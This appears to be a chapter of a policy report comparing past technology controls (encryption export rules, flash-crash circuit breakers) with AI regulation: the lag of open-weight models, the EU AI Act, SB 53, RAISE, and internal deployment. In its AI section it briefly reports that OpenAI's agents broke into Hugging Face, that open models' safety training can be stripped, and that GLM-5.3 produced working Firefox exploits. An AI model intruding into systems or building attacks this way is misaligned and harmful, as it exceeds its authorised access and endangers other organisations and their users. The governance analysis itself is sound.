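In the 1990s the US government largely failed to control the spread of encryption software. It had as much trouble controlling copies as Evo 2's developers had with their model, even though it had far more power than a group of biologists. The government had standing authority over exports and criminal penalties for violators, and it acted before most people had heard of the technology.

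### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, governments and armies were almost the only serious users, so US law classed encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a license from the State Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to keep reading them, and the FBI feared losing its wiretaps. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, quote a classified 1992 report in which the FBI warned that unregulated encryption would give criminals an "electronic sanctuary".

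No law restricted encryption inside the United States, but export rules weakened the encryption Americans could buy. Many companies sold only a weak version of their software instead of making a stronger one for the domestic market. In the mid-1990s the usual export limit was a 40-bit key. A codebreaker may have to try about a trillion possible values to find a 40-bit key, and each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

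### PGP and its author

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. He had hurried to finish it, partly because Senator Joe Biden had added language to a bill saying the government should be able to recover the plain text of messages. Zimmermann gave PGP to other Americans, which was legal. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) notes that he always denied putting it on the internet. People around the world were soon using it.

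US Customs opened a formal investigation in 1993. In a court declaration published by the digital-rights group EFF, Zimmermann said customs officers detained him at an airport near Washington in November 1994 and questioned him without his lawyer. The next year he arranged for MIT Press to print PGP's source code as a book, and asked for a license to export it. BRG's *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy* explains why this was awkward for the government. It could hardly prosecute Zimmermann for distributing the code electronically if it allowed the book, but if it refused, it would probably lose in court and might lose the rest of its encryption rules too.

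Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. *Zimmermann’s Senate testimony* (1996) describes PGP as the "de facto worldwide standard" for encrypted email, but that market was small. Several participants in the policy fight told Jarvis and Martin that PGP was too hard for ordinary people to use.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to give the public strong encryption that the police could still undo. The Clipper chip would encrypt telephone calls, and later chips would protect computer data. Under an arrangement called key escrow, federal agencies would keep a copy of every chip's key and release it when investigators had a court order. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a flaw in the chip's design, but the administration continued to pursue key escrow for another three years.

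In July 1996 the Clinton administration proposed that private companies, rather than the government, hold the encryption keys. That October it offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to build key access into later products. Companies had to show progress every six months to renew their licenses. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop such products, and it grew to more than fifty members.

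It is unclear how many of the companies that joined sincerely supported the plan. Jim Bidzos, whose encryption company RSA was one of them, wrote in September 1997 that the plan was like giving the government the keys to people's whole lives. The OECD, an organization of 29 mostly rich countries, had declined to support key escrow that May, and the European Commission rejected it in October. The administration had given up on the plan by about the end of the year.

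### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint. To show that this distinction made no sense, he wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages that turns a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license to publish the program, a set of instructions in English, or his academic paper. The department later dropped the requirement for the paper. Bernstein sued in February 1995.

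Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment. President Clinton had just moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which wrote new rules, so Bernstein had to challenge those as well. Patel struck them down in August 1997 but suspended her order two weeks later so that the government could appeal.

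In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld the district court's decision by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a license to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow, because officials had to approve the speech before it appeared. Officials could refuse a license on vague national security grounds or delay indefinitely by referring the application to the president, and no court could review a refusal. The dissenting judge argued that most people want encryption code to run it, not to read it, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech.

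Bernstein's victory was less complete than its reputation suggests. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court withdrew the opinion less than five months later for rehearing by a larger panel. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 Patel held that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. Other judges had disagreed with her. One in Washington dismissed a similar challenge in 1996, and one in Ohio rejected another in 1998, although an appeals court reversed the Ohio ruling in April 2000.

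### The rules of January 2000

The White House announced a new policy in September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* put it into force on January 14, 2000. Companies could now sell encryption of any strength to private customers in almost any country, usually after a technical review. People who published open-source code only had to email the government a copy or the web address. Many sales to foreign governments still needed a license, and restrictions on seven states, including Iran and North Korea, remained. In October 2000, a second version of *Revisions to Encryption Items* eased restrictions on sales to governments in the European Union and eight other countries.

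The government stopped trying to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands eight years and seven months after the release of PGP. It kept the reviews and some reporting requirements, so it could still see much of what companies were exporting.

### Why control failed

U.S. export rules restricted encryption software, which anyone could copy for free, and treated code on a disk differently from the same code on paper. By 1994 Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* had sold about 15,000 copies, more than 1,500 of them overseas, and any foreign reader could type in the code from its pages. When the programmer Phil Karn asked to export a disk containing that code, the State Department classified the disk as a defense article.

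Much of the knowledge was already available abroad. By 1990 cryptographers were holding annual conferences in Asia, Australasia and Europe as well as in California. In 1993 an American software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones. The group was lobbying against the export controls, but a presidential advisory committee reached a similar conclusion in 1998, finding that business customers refused to buy software without strong security and that the controls had helped competitors in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel. American firms were getting around the rules by having foreign partners add the encryption.

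This gave the software industry a reason to side with civil-liberties groups. The American Civil Liberties Union and the National Association of Manufacturers signed the same brief in support of Bernstein. Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the key-escrow fight and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign markets decided it. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's committee on encryption, agreed. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer until 1994, thought privacy groups would have been far weaker without Silicon Valley, but added that nobody had examined the companies' market forecasts very closely. The interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and 44 of the 55 people invited did not take part. Still, their accounts fit the sequence of events better than the claim that Blaze's discovery or PGP defeated the policy.

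The importance of the courts is harder to judge. McConnell recalled that briefings sent to the president never mentioned the lawsuits as relevant to key escrow, but Richard George, a former NSA technical director, thought the rulings were the main reason key escrow ended. Jarvis and Martin agree with McConnell, but their study stops in 1997. The courts may well have had more effect on the export rules. The White House announced that it would relax those rules four months after losing the Bernstein appeal, and by changing them it avoided a final judgment that might have bound it in future.

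### Whether losing was a bad outcome

Many people think it was fortunate that the government lost the fight over encryption. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* credits strong encryption with improving internet security and civil liberties and preparing the way for the online economy. In 1996, a National Research Council report ordered by Congress had already concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The next year, a group of leading cryptographers warned that a system for storing everyone's keys would be enormously complex and would make communications less secure. Encryption now protects banks, hospitals and pacemakers, and under such a system, a theft of the stored keys would have exposed them all.

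On this view, the executive branch made a mistake, and judges, expert advisers and allied governments corrected it by pushing back before key escrow had become part of the world's communications.

Baker disagrees, arguing that criminals and terrorists now misuse unbreakable encryption, as the NSA predicted. But the NSA also found other ways to read messages. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described the agency's long, secret effort to weaken commercial encryption products and influence international standards. The agency had secretly gained part of what it had failed to get openly, and the public had no chance to object. It is still interested in who publishes what, and in December 2026 it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

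Another criticism is that the victory for encryption enabled mass surveillance by companies by making it safe to shop and store data online. Bernstein replies on The cr.yp.to blog (2024) that internet commerce was already booming by 1999, while the controls were still in force.

### How far AI resembles encryption

Some parts of AI spread as encryption did. Researchers publish algorithms, and some companies release open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer can't monitor or withdraw such a model after release, and that users can often remove its safety training easily. The time governments have before a new capability becomes freely available therefore depends on how far open models trail closed ones.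 AISI, Epoch AI and the US government's AI testing center, CAISI, have all measured this gap.

| Source | Published | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, 2023–2025 | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
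| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability of two models | 4–7 months (6–10 in 2025) |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Some commentators think the gap has nearly closed. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a front-end coding test. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute put the gap at "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But the joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 was significantly behind the newest frontier models at hacking. Epoch also warns that its estimates may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models.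 The gap could be considerably longer for models that companies keep for internal deployment, which matter most for automated AI research.

AI differs from encryption mainly in the hardware it requires. Zimmermann could write PGP without a data center, so the government could not stop him by restricting hardware, whereas training a frontier model takes many thousands of scarce chips. Catching up with an existing frontier model takes far fewer. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴, or little more than 1% as many, to train its open model Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same on Epoch's index six months later. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Kimi K2.5 took far fewer operations to train.

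The legal position also differs between parts of AI. The Ninth Circuit protected source code because people write it for other people to read. It expressly left open the status of object code, the version a computer runs. Model weights, billions of numbers that nobody can read, seem closer to object code. Research papers and training code are closer to Snuffle, so a ban on publishing AI research would face much stronger objections than a limit on training runs, which restricts what a company does rather than what it publishes. A licensing law with clear criteria, deadlines and court review would avoid the faults the judges found in the encryption rules. The government could also try to show that publication would cause immediate and irreparable harm to the country, which it never claimed about Snuffle.

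The benign result of the 1990s may not carry over to AI, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a capable open model helps attackers as well as defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A few months later, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

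## Automated trading and the crash of 6 May 2010

Officials enforcing the encryption rules read applications one at a time and could delay an answer indefinitely, but a modern stock market moves too fast to oversee that way. Computers place and cancel orders in thousandths of a second, so regulators who want to stop a crash must decide on a response in advance and have other computers carry it out. American regulators had mostly not done this by May 6, 2010, when a plunge wiped out $862 billion in 20 minutes, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010). The market recovered most of the loss almost as quickly.

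### How computers trade

An investor with a large holding to sell often uses an algorithm that splits the order into small pieces and feeds them into the market over several hours. High-frequency traders also use computers, but they buy and sell all day, hold little at any moment, and earn a tiny amount on each trade. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees US stock markets, cited an estimate that these traders accounted for more than half of trading volume (SEC, 2010). They usually make trading easier for everyone else, because someone is nearly always ready to buy, but most have no duty to keep buying when prices fall.

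The crash began in Chicago, in the market for E-mini futures, which are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In May 2010 each contract was worth about $55,000, and all of them traded on one electronic system run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. When E-minis become cheap compared with the shares in the index, some traders buy the contracts and sell the shares. These trades keep the two prices together, but they also spread a fall in Chicago to New York within moments.

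### Four and a half minutes

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, published a joint reconstruction of the crash on September 30, 2010. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt on the afternoon of May 6. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the value of waiting buy orders in the E-mini market had dropped from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

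At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Officials identified it to *The New York Times* as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell this many contracts as part of a larger sale.

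Tying sales to volume created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and built up a net holding of about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Their trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, even though few buyers meant to keep the contracts. The E-mini fell 3% in those four minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth but ended up owning only about 200 more. The price dropped another 1.7%, and waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

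At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds, without any official or anyone at the exchange deciding to do so. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts, so nobody would have had time to decide.

The safeguard was meant to deal with stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level and can set one another off. According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *Journal of Finance*, 2017), it paused trading when a chain of such orders would have moved the E-mini outside a preset range of six index points either way. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. An auction then set the opening price, and the E-mini soon rose by more than 40 points.

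CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving buyers time to return and so starting the recovery. The company was praising its own product, but the timing gives its claim some support. The fund's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 or so by 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly. Buyers had therefore come back before the selling stopped. At such low prices they might have come back without the pause, and we can't tell from one case.

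The disruption in many individual stocks got worse after the E-mini had begun to recover. Trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or other problems. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together the pauses removed much of the demand for shares while the exchanges stayed open. Some firms went back to trading by hand and couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at stub quotes, placeholder offers at absurd prices that firms posted only because they were required to quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent, and some other shares sold for $100,000.

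Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and after the market closed the exchanges agreed to cancel all those trades.

The New York Stock Exchange had automatic slowdowns for single stocks, but other exchanges didn't have to follow them, so orders could go to those exchanges instead. The market-wide circuit breakers, which regulators had introduced after the crash of 1987, were not triggered. They required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones average, which was down about 9% at its lowest point. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading so late in the afternoon.

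### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including which account was on each side. Out of more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that traded constantly while keeping their holdings small, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts made up about 34% of trading volume on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself.

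The main finding is that the fastest traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The second-by-second relationship between their holdings and the price was statistically much the same during the fall as on the earlier days, whereas it changed for slower market makers. This counts against the idea that the fastest traders panicked. The size of their holdings also shows how little of the fund's selling they could have absorbed. Their combined holdings never went above roughly 4,000 contracts, and the total stayed below 6,000 even with the slower market makers included, while the fund was selling 75,000.

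But the high-frequency traders' normal behavior was not especially helpful in a crash. A traditional market maker buys when others are selling, which slows a fall. The high-frequency traders tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, at least over a few seconds. They were also very good at trading just before a price moved. On the three ordinary days, they did 58% of the buying that used up the last 100 contracts on offer before the price rose, compared with 34% of all buying that accepted existing offers. Kirilenko and colleagues think this fits a theory in which faster traders accept slower traders' outdated offers before those traders can change them.

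The study covers only completed trades, so it can't show which orders people withdrew, and it isn't presented as an explanation of what caused the crash. But it suggests that a group of automated systems can produce a disaster without any of them malfunctioning. A regulator who had inspected one firm's software the day before would probably have found nothing wrong.

### Five measures and their dates

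| Measure | SEC approval | In operation | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in single stocks | June 2010 | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Ban on stub quotes | November 2010 | December 2010 | 7 months |
| Market access rule | November 2010 | July 2011 | 14 months |
| Price bands | May 2012 | April 2013 | 2 years 11 months |
| Consolidated audit trail | July 2012 | June 2020, for brokers | 10 years 1 month |

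The SEC (2010) announced the first measure on June 10. If an S&P 500 stock moved 10% within five minutes, all US exchanges would simultaneously pause trading in it for five minutes, so traders could no longer avoid a pause by switching exchanges. The SEC needed no new law because it already had the authority to approve rules that the exchanges proposed. It approved these as a trial that would end in December. In September, the SEC (2010) extended the pauses to the Russell 1000, a broader list of companies, and clarified when exchanges would cancel mistaken trades.

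The pauses began more than three months before the final report on the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to May 18 and the full findings to September 30. Regulators could act before the final report because a sudden price move triggers a pause regardless of its cause.

The market access rule dealt with brokers who let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no checks. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chair, compared this to lending your car to an unlicensed friend. The rule required brokers to check each order automatically before it went out and block any that broke a pre-set credit limit or looked like an error. It came quickly partly because the SEC had already proposed it in January 2010, as WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010) recounts.

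Price bands replaced the pauses in single stocks, which stopped trading after a price had already jumped. The bands prevent trades at extreme prices. Posner, in *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*, explains that the limits are a set percentage above and below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The percentage is 5% for most large companies. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

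The exchanges submitted the plan in April 2011. Nazareth, Citera and colleagues (2012), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*, report that the SEC approved it on May 31, 2012, together with new market-wide circuit breakers. The breakers stop all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%, and close the market for the day at 20%. The index was down about 8.6% at its lowest on May 6, 2010, so the 7% threshold would have stopped trading that afternoon.

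The bands ran as a trial for six years before the SEC made them permanent. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) cites fairly good evidence that they work. More than 90% of the time, a price that reaches a limit moves away within five seconds, without a pause. The SEC's economists also found that the bands reduced extreme temporary swings compared with the earlier pauses. One study found more pauses and cancelled trades in less heavily traded stocks, but it covered a period when the system sometimes used inaccurate starting prices.

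The exchanges have had to fix the thresholds repeatedly. On August 24, 2015, a chaotic opening set off nearly 1,300 pauses, often several in the same security, because trading kept restarting at unrealistic prices. The exchanges fixed this in November 2017 by requiring an auction before trading could resume. When they proposed narrower bands for the first 15 minutes of the day, past data suggested that the number of pauses in stocks might quadruple. They expected traders to adapt, and the SEC accepted the change on condition that they study the results. The SEC can't calculate in advance a band width that blocks trades at absurd prices but still lets prices reflect real news, so it requires public reports every quarter and every year.

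Exchanges are preparing to open at night and are trying to set price limits before they do. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes a plan for fixed bands, generally 20% above and below prices from late in the day. The exchanges intend to replace these with more precise bands once they have some data.

The audit trail was meant to let regulators see what was happening, because in 2010 they had no single record of orders across the stock exchanges and had to assemble one after the crash. The SEC had proposed such a record by November 2010, and in July 2012 it ordered the exchanges to build a database that would follow every order from start to finish. The exchanges, which compete with one another, first had to agree on a design. The SEC approved it in 2016, the first contractor fell behind and lost the job in 2019, and brokers began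 sending data in June 2020. Disputes over cost and privacy have continued, and in 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the system's funding arrangement.

### Knight Capital and March 2020

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US stock trading, started using new software. A technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers, where the new orders triggered old, unused code. In about 45 minutes, the server sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Knight traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million, which nearly destroyed the company.

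The market access rule had been in force for a year and was supposed to prevent this kind of accident. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account involved, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and no one acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, its first case under the rule. The pauses in single stocks also did little to help, because they didn't operate in the first 15 minutes of the day and responded to a stock's price, not to one firm's losses.

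The market-wide circuit breakers faced their first real test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. They halted trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, each time after a 7% fall. On March 16 the market crossed that threshold about a second after it opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and industry advisers, concluded that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed the market. The exchanges were assessing their own rules, though nobody has shown that the halts did much harm.

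The trading halts of March 2020 did not stop the decline. The S&P 500 closed 12% lower on March 16 and kept falling until the Federal Reserve announced huge emergency support on March 23. In 2010 the companies behind the shares were worth about as much at 2:45 p.m. as at 2:30, so prices recovered once buyers had a moment to think. In 2020 the bad news was real, and a 15-minute halt could give people time to absorb it but could not fix the underlying problem.

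### When a pre-set trigger works

In all of these measures except the audit trail, people choose a threshold slowly and computers apply it quickly. The exchanges took two years to put the proposed price bands into operation, which allowed time for public comment and argument over the percentages. That delay no longer mattered once the bands were running, because the software could block a trade within milliseconds. A fixed rule also spares officials from having to find the courage to stop the market while powerful people are losing money. Baruch had wanted automatic penalties for atomic violations for similar reasons.

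A poorly chosen threshold can make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced circuit breakers that paused its stock market after a 5% fall and closed it for the day at 7%. The two thresholds were so close that investors had reason to rush to sell after the pause, before the market closed. It closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators then dropped the scheme, which they could do overnight with little harm.

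Trading also suits triggers unusually well, because a trigger needs something to measure and exchanges produce an exact public price for every trade. AI research has no such figure, which is a problem for the thresholds people now propose for it. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic varied widely depending on how it was calculated, and they relied partly on records that only the company holds.

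Orders to buy and sell listed shares also have to pass through licensed brokers and trading venues, so regulators can cover almost the whole market by changing the software at those firms. But an AI company can start an experiment on its own chips without going through another firm. Knight's case suggests that regulators should check that even licensed firms have connected the limits to their machines.

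Stopping a market for a few minutes does little harm, and trading can then resume, so regulators can set thresholds low and accept many false alarms. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterward. An AI company that stopped its research for three months would lose far more, and would fight much harder over whether the alarm was real. If the trigger came too late, nobody could undo the release of a dangerous model.

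Regulators also had time to investigate, taking 147 days to explain a fall that lasted four and a half minutes. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, the preliminary report alone drew on data for more than 19 billion shares and on the best prices for over 7,800 securities at every millisecond of the day. Even the final 2010 report was incomplete, as it did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house near London. In 2015 the Justice Department charged him with helping to cause the crash by placing large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed, partly because he had switched his program off a few minutes before prices hit bottom.

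The 147-day wait did little damage, because markets worked much as before while the investigators studied their data. AI systems could change a great deal in that time if their development were speeding up sharply.

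## The first AI statutes: the European Union, California and New York

AI changed a great deal while the European Union was writing its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by their use and would have banned a few practices and put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and legislators revised it after ChatGPT's release to cover them.

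The Act became law in June 2024, 38 months after the proposal. EU laws agreed at first reading, as this one was, take 17 months on average. The Act came into force that August, but its parts apply in stages.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
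| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | December 2026 | 1 year, from the proposal to amend the Act |

If the release of ChatGPT counts as the warning, the response lag for general-purpose models was 32 months. The Commission could not fine companies for ignoring the new duties until a year after that. The last of the high-risk rules will have taken 87 months, nearly as long as the average OSHA standard takes.

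### Two speeds inside one law

The high-risk duties depend on technical standards that show companies how to comply and on national authorities that check whether they do, and both were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus, which postponed most of these duties by 12 to 16 months. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on July 27, 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* points out that the regulation appeared in the EU's official journal only nine days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

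The same regulation banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers any other system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images, if the company selling it has not taken reasonable precautions. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, about four months after the regulation came into force.

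The ban could move quickly because it describes a result that anyone can recognize, and hardly anyone would defend the product in public. Companies also didn't have to wait for a technical standard, although they may still argue about which precautions are reasonable. The high-risk duties cover many industries and require companies to show that their data, testing and human supervision are good enough, which is hard to judge without agreed standards. Rules for automated AI research would probably resemble the high-risk duties more than the ban, because there is no agreed way to measure such research and some of the world's most valuable companies want to continue it.

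The Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to signature, so the EU can change an existing law quickly. But it had a fixed deadline, and its main effect was to give companies more time. NIH's frequent revisions of its recombinant DNA guidelines mostly loosened them too.

The Omnibus strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which now has sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including the company's own use of them. The Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. If a national authority asks it to act, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

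### California and New York

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have given the state more direct control over AI development. One version would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The bill that reached the governor also restricted a company's own use of a model, outside training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The technology industry lobbied hard against the bill, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law based on the size and cost of models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

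Newsom then commissioned a report from outside experts, who recommended transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, worked their findings into a milder bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, just under a year after its introduction.

New York's RAISE Act became milder in a similar way. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The National Law Review gives the threshold as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill's broad duties lacked "adequate specificity", and signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it. The replacement, which she signed in March 2026, drops the prohibition and closely follows California's law.

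| | EU AI Act (most powerful general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Nearly the same, for models with a link to New York |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model | The same, and register with the state every two years |
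| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue up to $300 million, while California could fine it up to $1 million per violation. Neither California's law nor New York's lets officials stop a training run or block a release. The state laws should help the two states keep pace with AI companies but do little to help them push back.

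The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt them, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed an override. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a draft bill to override some state laws was still circulating in Congress. California, meanwhile, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in.

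### Whether these laws reach AI that does AI research

A company may automate its research with a system it never releases, and these laws would apply to that system only if they cover internal deployment. The main provisions are roughly as follows.

| Provision | Effect on AI that a company uses for its own AI research |
|---|---|
| EU, Article 2(1): covers systems put into service, including for a company's "own use in the Union" | Probably covers them, if there is a link to the EU |
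| EU, recital 97: a model built into a company's own working system counts as placed on the market | Probably brings in the model's duties, with an exception for some internal processes |
| EU, Article 2(6): exempts systems built and used only for scientific research | Probably doesn't exempt commercial AI development |
| EU, Article 2(8): exempts research on a system before it goes into service | Exempts work on the new system, but not the use of an existing one to do that work |
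| California and New York: public reports on newly deployed models | Don't apply, because "deploy" means giving a third party access |
| California and New York: published safety frameworks | Must explain how the company handles catastrophic risk from internal use |
| California and New York: regular summaries of internal risk assessments | Apply, but officials keep them confidential |
| California and New York: incident reports | Apply, but only after something has gone wrong |

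*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the EU law can be read to cover most internal systems but calls the question open. Being covered as an AI system would achieve little by itself, because AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The more important duties apply to the general-purpose model inside the system, and they start when the company places the model on the market. Under recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, building the model into a larger system counts as placing it on the market. A company using a model for research would almost always have done this, because the model needs access to code, tools and computing power.

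But recital 97 also exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that its models that do AI research qualify because no customer uses them. The obvious reply is that a model is essential to the company's next product if it writes most of the code for it. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote, but it may be the companies' best argument.

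The exemption for scientific research is less promising for them. The Act leaves "scientific research" undefined but treats product-oriented research separately. Pistillo suggests borrowing the distinction from EU chemicals law, which reserves the scientific category for work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year but allows product research at full factory scale. Under a similar distinction for AI, training a model to behave deceptively in order to study deception would be science, while using AI to get more work out of a company's chips would be product development. Pistillo concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but does pure science, and a general discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product. Even so, Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, agree that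 speeding up commercial model development should not count as scientific research.

The link to the EU may be easier to avoid. An American company's internal system would come under the Act if staff in a European office used it or its output, but the company could presumably prevent this by denying those staff access to both.

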